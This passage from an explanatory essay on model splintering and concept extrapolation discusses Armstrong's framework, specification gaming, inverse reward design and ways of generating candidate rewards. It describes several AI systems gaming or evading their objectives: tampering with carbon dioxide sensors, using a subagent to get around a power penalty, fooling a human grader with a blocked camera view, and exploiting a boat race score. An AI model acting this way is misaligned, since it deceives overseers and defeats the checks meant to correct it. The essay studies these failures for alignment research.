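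Filan then asked how to program this. Armstrong first suggested that bizarre extensions would cancel out, since for every one that reverses a preference there is another that doubles it. Filan objected that averaging a preference with its exact opposite leaves no preference. Armstrong compared the problem with ordinary induction, where a prior makes some hypotheses more plausible than others from the start. He would base the prior partly on complexity, without depending on it too much, and partly on the fact that other human values don't suddenly reverse. He would also use people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. *Reward splintering for AI design* lists some that could guide an extension: consistency, respect for the individual, conservatism, simplicity and analogy with other values.

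This is a sensible answer, but it means that the mathematics doesn't determine what is natural. What is natural depends on information about people, much of it expressed in concepts that can themselves splinter. "Respect for the individual" is no better defined in a strange future than "death" was before heart transplants. Armstrong accepts that judging whether a concept has extrapolated well relies on values that must be extrapolated too.

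Simplicity isn't a neutral criterion either, because it depends on which features the model already has. In Armstrong's example, a model could gain a feature for temperature or one for how far the temperature is from normal. A reward for staying close to normal takes a single term if the model has the distance feature, but needs a calculation if it has only the temperature. Langosco and colleagues likewise could not say in advance whether "yellow" or "diagonal line" was simpler for their maze agent.

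Sometimes the unnatural extension is the right one. One commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot ought to leave these two alone, but the naturalness condition is supposed to exclude a reward with an exception for two particular objects. The robot could make the exception if it knew what a display case is for, which again requires knowledge about people.

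New data can at least narrow the choice. Armstrong told AXRP about a simple task in which each image shows either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A classifier could instead use the upper left curve of one zero or any of hundreds of other fragments. If it then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, or the reverse, it should distinguish the top digit from the bottom one. If it sees images that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it should distinguish left from right. On this account, a system needs to consider only the extensions that give different results in its new surroundings.

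### From one imperfect model to the next

Theorists often start from an ideal reasoner and ask how closely a practical system can approximate it. The best-known ideal is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its observations. Armstrong thinks this approach neglects how a system's current imperfect model relates to the imperfect model it will have later.

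Armstrong's clearest argument concerns ontological crises, in which an agent replaces the model of the world that its goals refer to. Suppose AIXI has been assuming classical physics and then receives evidence for quantum mechanics. It shifts probability from one set of programs to another, as it does after every observation, and its predictions remain good. But the calculation doesn't mark this shift as unusual, so the agent has no warning that a goal stated in classical terms may have lost its meaning. An agent that compared its old and new models could recognise the change and become more cautious or ask for help. Armstrong accepts that, given a rich enough set of hypotheses, one can always redescribe such a change in Bayesian terms afterwards. He thinks this is misleading because the hard part is working out what to do about a feature missing from the original set.

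A practical argument is that many tasks need only a partial solution. A factory robot doesn't need a complete theory of what makes something a blegg if people remove the odd objects before they reach it. It just needs some way to handle any they miss. Similarly, a moral theory that holds in the actual universe would be easier to construct than one that holds in every possible universe. Some dilemmas, such as how to treat a species created to be willing slaves, may never arise if nobody creates such a species.

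In ethics, there may be no ideal to approximate. Some philosophers think people discover moral truths and others think people must construct morality, but neither group has produced a complete system that a programmer could implement. People manage with partial rules and some sense of what would improve or extend them. Armstrong's favourite example, from AXRP, is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The result contradicts what the phrase's writers intended, but he sees a relatively straight line from one to the other.

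The concept of honour has splintered more. It has meant reputation, chastity, personal integrity and vengeance, among much else, though people in honour cultures probably felt that it was one definite thing. Armstrong asks what advice we would give Homer if he were programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Telling him to use modern concepts instead wouldn't solve the problem, because ours will splinter too. A programmer today might choose happiness, which currently goes along with friends, health, freedom and a continuous sense of identity. We can confidently say that statues of happy people don't count as happy people. But Armstrong thinks there is no answer to whether a being with no continuity of experience could be happy, so people will have to choose one.

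This suggests a distinction between two kinds of ambiguity. When DeepMind's robot arm flipped the Lego brick, everyone watching knew that this was not stacking, and they could have told the system so by giving it more feedback. But if people have no settled view, asking them more questions can't reveal one, and someone has to resolve the ambiguity another way. A system that treated the second situation like the first might mistake its supervisor's hasty answer for a fact about human values.

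Each step in an extrapolation may look reasonable while the whole sequence leads somewhere that people would have rejected at the start. The votes-for-women example doesn't remove this worry, because we judge its success by the values at the end of the sequence, and someone who had followed a worse path might look back on it with equal approval. Armstrong's advice to compare each new model with the original training environment gives some protection, but it can't settle questions if that environment contained no evidence about them. He told AXRP that no theory guarantees that extrapolating human values will work or shows that it must fail.

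To respond to splintering in this way, a system has to detect that its reward has splintered, produce candidate rewards that extend it, and act sensibly while more than one candidate remains. Armstrong thinks that producing the right candidate may be harder than choosing among them. Most machine-learning methods produce only one candidate, so if it is wrong, there is no better one to choose. When there are several, he regards asking a person to choose as a stopgap for current systems.

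### Is splintering a new problem?

Armstrong describes an ontological crisis as what happens "when models of physics splinter" and out-of-distribution behaviour as the current machine-learning version of the problem. Franklin and colleagues similarly call splintering a variation on out-of-distribution failure. A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post doubted that the link was so close, and gave the example of a classifier that is trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs and learns to go by colour. A picture of a white cat takes it out of distribution, but it still uses the same pixels as its features and has not refined its model. The commenter suggested that splintering is something a learning system does to itself, unlike going out of distribution, which happens to it. The commenter added that most deep neural networks never change their set of features, and that training changes only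 the parameters behind their predictions.

Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since ideas for dealing with one situation may help with the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. Designers might improve a system's environment or help it detect a change to keep it from going out of distribution, but they would alter how it learns to keep it from splintering its own concepts. The two agreed that the remedies may be much the same once either problem has started. Armstrong said he was mainly interested in what an agent could do for itself when it suspects it is out of distribution, preferably without anyone having to switch it off.

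The formalism does cover the white cat. *Technical model refinement formalism* lists "environment extension" as a type of refinement, in which the features stay the same and the set of environments grows. "Black animal" and "cat-shaped animal" both fit the training pictures, but they classify a white cat differently. The commenter's example also shows that the classifier need not make this transition itself. It labels the white cat a dog without detecting a problem, and only an observer with a wider model can see that anything has splintered. The definition therefore describes what a system ought to detect, but an ordinary network won't detect it unless someone adds a way of doing so.

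The commenter also proposed avoiding reward splintering by defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and commands to the agent's own machinery. Those features remain however much the rest of the model changes, so the reward stays stable. But it also becomes a proxy that is especially easy to game. An AI rewarded for low readings from carbon dioxide sensors could take control of the sensors, and its reward would still be well defined even though the readings no longer tracked carbon dioxide.

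Another commenter asked how splintering differs from *underspecification*, the established term for a training process that could return many different predictors with about the same measured performance. Machine learning researchers also use the term "predictive multiplicity" for problems that allow competing models with conflicting predictions. The commenter wondered whether the only difference was that Armstrong was writing about alignment, or whether splintering referred to individual features that fail to generalise, as opposed to whole models.

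The older terms are adequate for many examples. The many weightings that fit the rube data and the goals that fit CoinRun's original levels are both textbook cases of underspecification. Splintering adds a reference to a particular change of model. The same underspecified training data can be harmless in a new environment where colour, texture, shape and glow still coincide, but splinter in another where they don't. This is a helpful but modest refinement of the older idea.

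The bigger difference appears with concepts like death. Engineers with underspecified data can often collect better data, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in 2% of levels. More death certificates from before the age of transplants would not have helped anyone decide whether a patient on the operating table was dead, because the doctors who signed them had never had to separate the two meanings. Underspecification in the commenter's sense concerns predictors that fit the available data equally well, not how people should extend a concept they have not finished defining. Model splintering covers both, which makes the term less precise but lets it describe a problem that better data alone can't solve.

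The breadth of model splintering is also a reason for caution. Armstrong found that he could connect almost every recent post he read on AI safety to it, and he warned that "cure-alls cure nothing". He designed the formalism to be general and later restated it in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. In his slides, he wrote that the shortcomings of that version include features that are not well integrated and transitions between models that are not so easy to understand. He told AXRP that he wanted to be sure one framework could express any change of ontology, but did not know whether the framework was useful except as a tool for thinking.

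Armstrong also found it easy to invent toy worlds in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. It succeeds when the familiar concepts approximate a simple underlying reality, as they mostly do in physics. It fails when there are too many possible extensions and a bad choice would do too much harm. No simple function underlies human values, yet people have extended some of them without disaster. Armstrong thinks experiments, far more than theory, will show how hard it is for an AI to do the same.

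## Is specification gaming a failure of extrapolation?

The concept of death splintered because medicine changed what could happen to someone whose heart had stopped. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the game did not change when the agent found the lagoon. Franklin and colleagues nevertheless extend their diagnosis from splintered concepts to Goodhart's law and wireheading. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) goes further and concludes that most alignment failures are failures of value generalisation, his current term for value extrapolation. If he is right, AI systems game specifications largely because they lack this skill, and systems that had it would do so much less.

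### The argument in steps

Neither work lays the argument out formally, but between them they support this reconstruction:

1. A proxy is adequate in the situations its designers had in mind when they defined it.
2. Optimisation pushes the system into situations unlike those.
3. In some of the new situations, the proxy and the intended objective separate.
4. A system that keeps following the proxy there fails its designers, whereas a system that had extended the intended objective would not.

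The conclusion is that the system extended the wrong thing, and that it needed the ability to extend the right one.

Armstrong thinks optimisation leads to unusual situations because an optimising AI searches for unusual ways to satisfy its goal that score more. A high score is easy to get in these situations, often because the difficult part of the task is missing. The AXRP interview connects this with alignment researcher Nate Soares's idea that capabilities may at some point become much easier to generalise than goals. A system would then have a better model of the world and more ways to influence it, but its goal would still be defined in terms of the old model.

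A short proof supports the claim that serious gaming requires the proxy and the objective to separate somewhere. Let U be the true value of an outcome and V its proxy score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x\* is the best outcome by U and x̂ the best by V, then

$$U(\hat{x}) \ge V(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \ge V(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

If the proxy is accurate to within one point everywhere, even optimising it perfectly loses at most two points. A large loss therefore requires a reachable outcome where the proxy is badly wrong. That outcome could be in a strange future or in the middle of the training simulator, and only the first case looks much like a problem of extrapolation.

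Some Goodhart failures don't fit the argument. Franklin and colleagues explain Goodhart's law partly by noting that selecting on a proxy selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal as well as for the goal. A basketball team that drafts on height does this, and it can be disappointed even if height predicts skill as well after the draft as it did before. The team should lower its expectations, which doesn't require extending the concept of a good player to a new setting.

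### Falsified sensors and a formula for power

The carbon dioxide sensor example supports the argument well. While the AI can't reach the sensors, low readings and low carbon dioxide go together, so both "lower the readings" and "lower the carbon dioxide" are consistent with every reward it has received. The correlation breaks when the AI gains access to the sensors, because it can now change the readings directly, even though the atmosphere is the same as before. Armstrong diagnoses wireheading as the system mistaking the reward signal, which is only information about the reward, for the reward itself.

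But the intended objective fits the data only until the AI tampers with one sensor and learns from the result. The AI then receives a high reward without any change in the air. This result fits "lower the readings" but not "lower the carbon dioxide". To avoid learning the wrong objective, the AI would have to recognise the problem before tampering or refuse to treat the falsified reading as evidence.

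Franklin and colleagues say that continual learning, by which they mean retraining on new data during deployment, is essential for concept extrapolation. But retraining on rewards from the falsified sensors would make this failure worse. New data would help only if it came from a source the AI had not corrupted, such as independent air samples.

Armstrong's other example is attainable utility preservation, a method from Turner and colleagues for stopping an AI from gaining too much power or causing large side effects while it does its job. The method penalises the AI for each action according to the formula

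$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{R' \in \mathcal{R}} \left| Q_{R'}(s,a) - Q_{R'}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

where s is the current state, a the action and ∅ the option of doing nothing. The set 𝓡 contains auxiliary rewards, which stand for goals the AI could pursue but hasn't been given. Q_R′(s, a) is the total reward the AI could expect under R′ if it took action a now and then did its best to pursue R′. Each term therefore measures how much the action would change the AI's ability to achieve some other goal. The vertical bars make losses of ability count as much as gains.

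With some difficulty, Armstrong constructed a situation in which an AI escaped this constraint by using a subagent, a second agent that acts for the first. To take an invented example, suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and an AI that did nothing could earn 10 under one and 6 under the other. Seizing a factory would raise these totals to 30 and 20, for a penalty of 20 + 14 = 34. The AI could instead avoid any penalty by building a subagent that seizes the factory, runs it for the AI's main goal, and makes sure the AI itself could still earn exactly 10 and 6.

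In typical situations, what the AI itself can achieve correlates with how much power is working towards its goal. This correlation fails once the AI can build a suitable subagent. Armstrong concludes that we need an AI that can extend the concept of power instead of applying the formula.

But an AI that has only the formula has no concept to extend. It computes the penalty correctly, and nothing in the calculation indicates that the designers were concerned about power. The designers would have to give it more information, such as examples of what they do and don't count as gaining power, and get it to treat the formula as a rough guide to that concept. This would be a different design from the one Armstrong defeated.

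### The block, the boat and the fooled grader

The easiest cases for concept extrapolation are those in which the intended objective fits all the training data, but the system learns something else that also fits. Franklin and colleagues mention a classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in medical images. It had learned to detect chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition, so it was no help in finding patients who still needed treatment. Detecting collapsed lungs would also have fit the labels, and CoinRun is a similar case.

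The standard examples of specification gaming are mostly different.

| Case | Correlation that broke | When it broke | Does the intended objective fit the reward data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide sensors | Low readings and less carbon dioxide | When the AI could reach the sensors | Yes, until the AI learns from a false reading |
| Attainable utility preservation | The AI's own abilities and the power serving its goal | When the AI could build a suitable subagent | There are no data about power, only a formula |
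| Flipped block | Height of the brick's bottom face and lifting the brick | During training, when the arm flipped the brick | No |
| Boat race | Points and progress around the course | During training, when the agent found the lagoon | No |
| Fooled grader | Human approval and a real grasp | During training, when the hand blocked the view | Only if the AI allows for what the grader could see |

The robot arm received a reward for turning the brick over, which is hard to explain if the objective was to pick the brick up. The arm may never have experienced the link between height and lifting that its designers relied on. If it flipped a brick before it first lifted one, it had no reliable pattern to extrapolate to a new situation.

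The boat is a harder case for the argument because its rewards supported the wrong goal, whereas CoinRun's supported the right and wrong goals equally well. Throughout the later part of training, the boat's agent earned more points by circling than it could have earned by racing normally. Anyone who inferred the objective from those rewards alone would conclude that the designers wanted the boat to hit targets.

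Armstrong uses the boat to explain what value generalisation would add to ordinary learning. He writes that exploration might show that endless circling earns the most points, but the system would also have to work out that circling isn't a desired extension of the original goal. This fairly describes what the designers would want, but the original goal was finishing the race, and the agent received only the score.

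### Treating the score as evidence

The boat can still count as a failure of extrapolation if its score is evidence about what the designers wanted in a limited range of cases. Write r(x) for the reward that the agent receives for behaviour x, and R(x) for its value to the designers. An ordinary reinforcement learner acts as though r(x) = R(x) for everything it tries. The alternative is to assume only that

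$$r(x) \approx R(x) \quad \text{for } x \in D$$

where D is the set of cases the designers had in mind when they chose the reward. Outside D, r might be badly wrong.

Suppose three human players finish the boat race in three, four and five minutes and score 1,100, 1,000 and 900 points (the numbers are invented). The goals "score as many points as possible" and "finish as fast as possible" rank these runs in the same order. The agent then scores 1,200 by circling in the lagoon and never finishing. If the data D includes the agent's run, that run is strong evidence against "finish as fast as possible". If D contains only ordinary racing, both goals fit it, and the agent has to decide which one to extend to the lagoon. Inverse reward design, a method that treats a written reward as evidence about the true one, relies on a similar assumption.

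The agent doesn't know what is in D. Points look the same to it whether they come from the course or the lagoon. To tell them apart, it would need outside information, such as the fact that CoastRunners is a racing game and that people who play racing games usually want to finish. OpenAI suggested training on many similar games, which is one way to provide this information. An agent that has only the score can hardly be faulted for failing to infer a purpose it couldn't learn from the score.

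A system needs information about where its reward is reliable, because distrusting every unusual reward would also rule out good strategies. A Go program that ignored rewards from moves its designers had never imagined would have missed AlphaGo's Move 37. AlphaGo's designers could trust its reward even for strange moves because they wanted it to win the game, whereas the boat's score was reliable only for ordinary racing.

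The fooled grader is a more promising case, because people's mistakes have causes that an AI could learn about. Mistaken approvals contradict the intended objective if the AI takes approval to mean that the robot hand grasped the object, but they fit it if approval means that the grader *believed* the hand had grasped the object. Under the second interpretation, the AI could predict that the same grader would have disapproved after seeing the hand from the side. But an AI that understood the grader's mistakes this well would also know how to cause them.

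### A bad reward, weak oversight or too much optimisation?

Krakovna and colleagues, who blame gaming on misspecified tasks, explain the boat race by saying that its target-hitting points worked as a shaping reward and changed which policy was best. They note that a shaping reward can do this unless it is potential-based. A potential-based reward gives each state s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and pays the agent for changes in that number:

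$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. Take γ = 1 for simplicity, and suppose a boat moves from position 40 to 45, then to 42 and back to 40. It earns 5, −3 and −2, which add up to nothing. Any other closed loop also adds up to zero, because whatever the boat gains by moving forward it loses by going back. Circling the lagoon would therefore have been worthless under this reward, and no one would have needed to teach the agent what racing is for.

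Designers can use this remedy only if they know what counts as progress. In a boat race they do, so misspecification is the simpler diagnosis. The same is true of the flipped block, where measuring from a better reference point would have removed the reward for flipping.

Misspecification is less satisfying as a complete diagnosis when the designers couldn't reasonably have known what to write. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot, meant to learn to walk, that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They say the underlying problem was a failure of abstraction, in which the designers relied on false assumptions about the simulator's physics. A designer may make such an assumption without realizing it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore ask whether we can build agents that correct false assumptions instead of gaming them, which is close to the aim of concept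 extrapolation. The two diagnoses are compatible, but they differ on how much of the problem designers can fix themselves.

Another possible diagnosis is weak oversight. A second camera would have exposed the trick that fooled the grader, and Krakovna and colleagues say that additional feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit errors in a learned reward. Armstrong replies that good oversight also depends on concepts that can splinter. People can't use a list of the expected positions of atoms, so an AI has to summarise its plans for them and decide which details matter, such as whether to mention the suffering of insects. People also have to answer without coercion, but it isn't always obvious what counts as coercion. Holding a gun to someone's head clearly counts, but a warning that their child will die unless they act at once may be either manipulation or information they need.

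This is a good reply for decisions about unfamiliar futures, but it hardly applies to the example of the robot hand and the ball. The evaluators in that case understood what grasping was and only needed a better view.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the danger of any proxy comes from optimising it too hard. It argues that no one can tell in advance where optimisation starts to do harm, so general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on how far they optimise. Without one, according to the paper, continued optimisation is liable to lead to an irreversible loss of control.

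In some controlled settings, researchers can locate the breaking point of a proxy reward. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n selection held far beyond the data they had fitted it to, but they could measure the gold reward directly, and designers usually can't measure what they really want. The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found are also a reason for caution.

A limit on optimisation also doesn't specify what the system should do instead. If OpenAI had stopped training before the agent found the lagoon, the boat might not have circled, but it might not have learned to finish the race either. Limits are most useful when stopping early still leaves a system that does the job well enough. They could also give people time to notice that a proxy had failed, so they aren't a substitute for extrapolation in the way that a corrected reward sometimes is.

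The case for concept extrapolation is strongest where designers can't list the failures beforehand. They could secure today's sensors against a known attack or change the power penalty to account for one kind of subagent, but a more capable AI might find another way around these fixes. The block, the boat and the fooled grader each had a much simpler fix. An AI that understood the intended objective and acted on it would have avoided all three failures, but that doesn't mean the lack of such an AI caused them.

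### One problem or several?

Armstrong's account can cover the boat if he defines splintering broadly enough. In his 2026 formulation, a model can splinter simply because an agent realises it has extra options, so finding the lagoon was a splintering even though the game stayed the same. There is some justification for this definition, since a reward can be safe until an agent gains a new policy, as with the cleaning robot that learns to dump dust.

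However, finding Move 37 would also count as model splintering, as would almost anything else an agent learns to do. The definition covers all the failures but also many successes, so knowing that a model has splintered doesn't help much in judging whether something has gone wrong or how to repair it. Armstrong's 2020 warning that "cure-alls cure nothing" applies here.

Franklin and colleagues advise policymakers to encourage testing on data that differ noticeably from the training data. Such tests could expose the chest-drain classifier by including patients who haven't been treated. But the boat was already failing in training, where anyone watching could see the problem, and testing it elsewhere would not have corrected its score. To infer the right goal, the classifier would need to find another explanation of the correct labels, while the boat would need a reason to overrule its rewards.

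Armstrong accepts that his case rests on a judgement call that it makes sense to group these problems and tackle them directly as one. He calls this the true crux, and proposes to settle it by attempting the project and seeing whether the framework brings quick success or splits into unconnected problems. For specification gaming, that means a method has to find the right goal among several that fit correct data, and also cope with rewards that favour the wrong goal.

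## How could a system recover the intended objective and act on it safely?

Suppose people train an AI by rewarding it for videos of happy humans, hoping it will learn to make humans happy. Armstrong uses this example to explain what he wants from concept extrapolation. The rewards fit the intended goal, but they also fit the goal of making videos of happy people, and a very capable system with the second goal might fill the universe with videos. He wants the system to first produce both goals as candidate rewards, and then either find out which is right or act in a way that is acceptable under both. He takes the names of these two stages from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022).

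Armstrong would count it as a good success if "make people happy" merely appeared among the candidates. He told AXRP that the video goal will always fit the training data best, because the rewards were attached to videos. But he said he strongly believed, though he had not proved, that a system with a good model of the world should connect the videos far more easily with the happiness of real people than with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

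### Producing candidates that disagree

Lee and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to distinguish cows from camels. All the cows in its labelled pictures stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so it could learn to use either the animal or the background. Ordinary training returns one classifier, usually the one that uses the simplest feature. Training several networks from different random starting points doesn't help much, because they share a bias towards simple features.

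Lee and colleagues instead train one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. They also give it unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use it, and some of these show cows on sand or camels on grass. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \text{error}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} \text{overlap}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \text{imbalance}(f_i)$$

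where f_i is head number i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the labelled pictures, so every head has to fit the training data.

The second term makes the heads differ on the unlabelled pictures. It is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

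$$\text{overlap}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

Here ŷ_i is head i's prediction. The KL divergence compares how often each pair of predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent. Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and the first head classifies them by the animal.

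| Second head | Share of pictures on which the heads agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Also goes by the animal | 100% | 0.69 |
| Gives the opposite of the first head's answer | 0% | 0.69 |
| Goes by the background | 50% | 0 |

The middle row shows why Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement. A head that always contradicts the first disagrees as much as possible but relies on the same feature. Only the head that uses the background brings the term to zero.

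A head that classified every unlabelled picture as a cow would also have zero mutual information with the first, since its output never varies. The third term discourages this by penalising a head whose overall proportions of "cow" and "camel" differ from those the designers expect. The designers can use the proportions in the labelled data if the new setting is likely to have a similar mix.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, get diversity without using any pictures from the new setting. They train a collection of classifiers and penalise each pair by

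$$\delta(h) = \nabla_h g_1(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_2(h)$$

at every training example, where h is the network's internal description of the example and g₁ and g₂ are the two classifiers' top scores. A gradient shows which changes to h would alter a score most. If h had just two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background, a classifier that used only the animal might have the gradient (1, 0) and one that used only the background (0, 1). Their product is 0, whereas two classifiers that both used the animal would have a product of 1. Since all the classifiers give the same answers at the training examples but have different slopes there, their answers diverge as they move away from those examples.

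The methods differ mainly in what they need to know about the new setting. Teney and colleagues' classifiers can be ready before anyone has seen it, but they may differ in ways that never matter there. Lee and colleagues' heads differ on images that the system will actually face. This fits Armstrong's view that unlabelled data show which features no longer occur together, and therefore which extensions a system has to consider. Lee and colleagues also found Teney and colleagues' gradient method sensitive to image size, although with many more models it could beat theirs on small images. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

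Neither method determines how many candidates to produce. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, each image was a grid of four smaller pictures, any of which was enough to predict the label. Two heads could not cover four features, and the researchers say using the right number of heads was crucial. They knew that number because the images had been built with four features, but nobody knows how many things usually go along with human happiness.

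The same idea can produce rewards instead of classifiers. In *CoinRun*, Aligned AI's researchers applied their proprietary algorithm, ACE, to the platform game in which standard agents learn to run right rather than get the coin. ACE compared situations that earned a reward in training with unlabelled images from 50 levels where the coin was in a different place. It produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

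This works for CoinRun because both goals fit the training rewards. In CoastRunners, the points favoured driving the boat in circles, so the first term of the loss would exclude the goal the designers wanted.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A system given a flawed reward can still treat the intended objective as a possibility if it doesn't take the reward literally in every environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. In its example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight through it.

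The method represents a reward as a weighted sum w·φ(ξ), where ξ is a path, φ(ξ) lists its features, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground, and w gives the weight of each feature. If w\* stands for the weights Alice really wants, the probability that she writes the weights w̃ is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi})$$

where M̃ is the training environment and φ̃ the average features of the paths that the robot would take there if it followed w̃. The number β expresses how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to say how probable any weights w are as the true ones, given what she wrote:

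$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

P(w) is the prior probability of w. Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Without Z̃(w), weights that assign high value to all behaviour would look probable for that reason alone.

No path in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The weight on lava then disappears from both the exponential and Z̃(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading Alice's reward does not change the robot's beliefs about lava. The robot treats the lava weight as unknown, although Alice effectively set it to zero.

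The robot also has to plan in a way that uses this uncertainty. If it maximises the expected reward, it behaves exactly as if the average weights were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and choose the path that does best under the worst of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10 and every step costs 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes eight steps and avoids it. The robot considers three possible values for a square of lava. (The numbers are invented.)

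| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the direct route, while one that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the second robot would also avoid an unfamiliar square that held a pot of gold. Its caution depends on which outcome is given zero reward. If the starting position is given zero, for instance, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

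They also built a version that resembles reward hacking. The robot has two sensors that give matching readings of the ground throughout training. In the test, one sensor registers lava as the target and the other registers it as grass. A robot that follows the written reward literally may head for the lava. The cautious robot instead goes to the target that both sensors identify, because a reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training.

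The method could help with the boat race only if someone specified that M̃ was ordinary racing, without the lagoon. It also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot describes the ground only by colour values, for example, there may be no weighted sum of them that means "avoid lava".

### Asking a person

Caution limits what a system can do, but a small amount of information can often make it unnecessary. In Lee and colleagues' method, the system finds the unlabelled pictures on which its heads disagree most, asks a person to label them, and keeps the head that gets the most right. One labelled picture of a cow on sand is enough to distinguish an animal classifier from a background classifier. Random pictures are less efficient because the heads agree about many of them, but people can label them in advance. A third option, which requires no new labels,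 is to use software to highlight the part of a picture that each head relies on, so that a person can see whether it is the animal or the sand.

ACE's question in the CoinRun experiment was similarly simple. It could show a person two images, each scoring highly on one of its candidates, and the person's choice gave it one bit of information. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) instead ask the designer to compare reward functions. They choose the comparisons that should reveal most about the true reward, and update the probabilities from inverse reward design after each answer. The designer can compare simple, linear rewards while the system infers a more complicated one.

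Human feedback is slow and costly, so Armstrong suggests that an AI should ask for it when its reward splinters. To do this, the AI has to notice the splintering. One commenter warned him that measures of uncertainty suppress many kinds of failure but can't guarantee that every dangerous situation will be caught. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree, and that he was thinking more about how to automate what the system does after it detects a problem.

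Another commenter, responding to his explanation of the approach in 2022, was cautiously optimistic about generating candidates and detecting conflicts between them, but much less sure what to do after that. With an image classifier, one can print some pictures and ask a person about them. In an advanced AI, the two conflicting concepts may be abstractions too complicated for a person to understand, and the commenter did not know how to write code that would ask a person about them.

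The commenter considered making the AI want to find out what people mean, so that it would use its intelligence to frame the question. But asking people is supposed to catch mistakes in the AI's motivation. If the AI asks well only when it is already motivated to learn what people want, asking can't independently check that part of its motivation.

A partial answer is to show people the consequences of each candidate instead of the concepts behind it. This worked in CoinRun because a picture of the character at the coin looks different from a picture of it at the wall. But it could fail even in Armstrong's own example, because a picture of a world full of happy people may look just like a frame from a video of happy people. The person would need to know what lies outside the picture, and the AI would have to identify this as the relevant difference and report it honestly.

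### Acting before the answer is known

A system may have to act before it gets an answer, and people may have no answer to some questions. Armstrong suggests a conservative mixture of the candidate rewards, such as the sum of their logarithms. Suppose the AI has a budget of 10 units, and each unit buys either one happy person or 100 videos of happy people. If it spends x on people, it gets x people and 100(10 − x) videos.

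The average of the two counts is highest when x = 0, because a unit spent on videos adds 100 to the total and a unit spent on people adds only one. The AI buys 1,000 videos and no people. The sum of the logarithms is

$$\log x + \log\big(100(10 - x)\big) = \log x + \log(10 - x) + \log 100$$

The low price of videos now adds only the constant log 100, which doesn't affect the choice. The rest is highest when x = 5, so the AI buys five happy people and 500 videos. It will never leave either count at zero, because the logarithm falls without limit as a count approaches zero.

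Averaging is sometimes reasonable. In *CoinRun*, a "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of its two candidates without asking anyone which was right. This was reasonable because an agent can get the coin and then run to the end of the level, and neither candidate offers unlimited extra reward for pursuing it alone. Averaging fails in the budget example because the goals compete for the same resources and one takes far fewer resources to satisfy.

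If we add a third, spurious candidate, which counts smiling mannequins at 1,000 per unit, the sum of the three logarithms is highest when the AI spends a third of the budget on each.

| Candidates in the mixture | Spent on people | Happy people |
|---|---|---|
| People, videos | 5 | 5 |
| People, videos, mannequins | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| People and 99 spurious candidates that compete for the budget | 0.1 | 0.1 |

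The mannequins get a share of the budget although no one wants them, and that share is the same however cheap they are. Splitting the video goal into two, one for colour and one for black and white, would also leave less for the right candidate. The right candidate's share therefore depends partly on how the candidates are generated. Designers could give each logarithm a weight, and the AI would then divide the budget in proportion to the weights. But they would have to know which candidates deserve more weight, and the mixture was supposed to make much of that knowledge unnecessary.

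The result also depends on where counting starts. If the first candidate counts ten happy people who already exist, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on videos, because adding more happy people is then worth less than adding more videos. That may be harmless if the AI can't use the resources that keep those ten people happy, but otherwise it could have a reason to take some of those resources.

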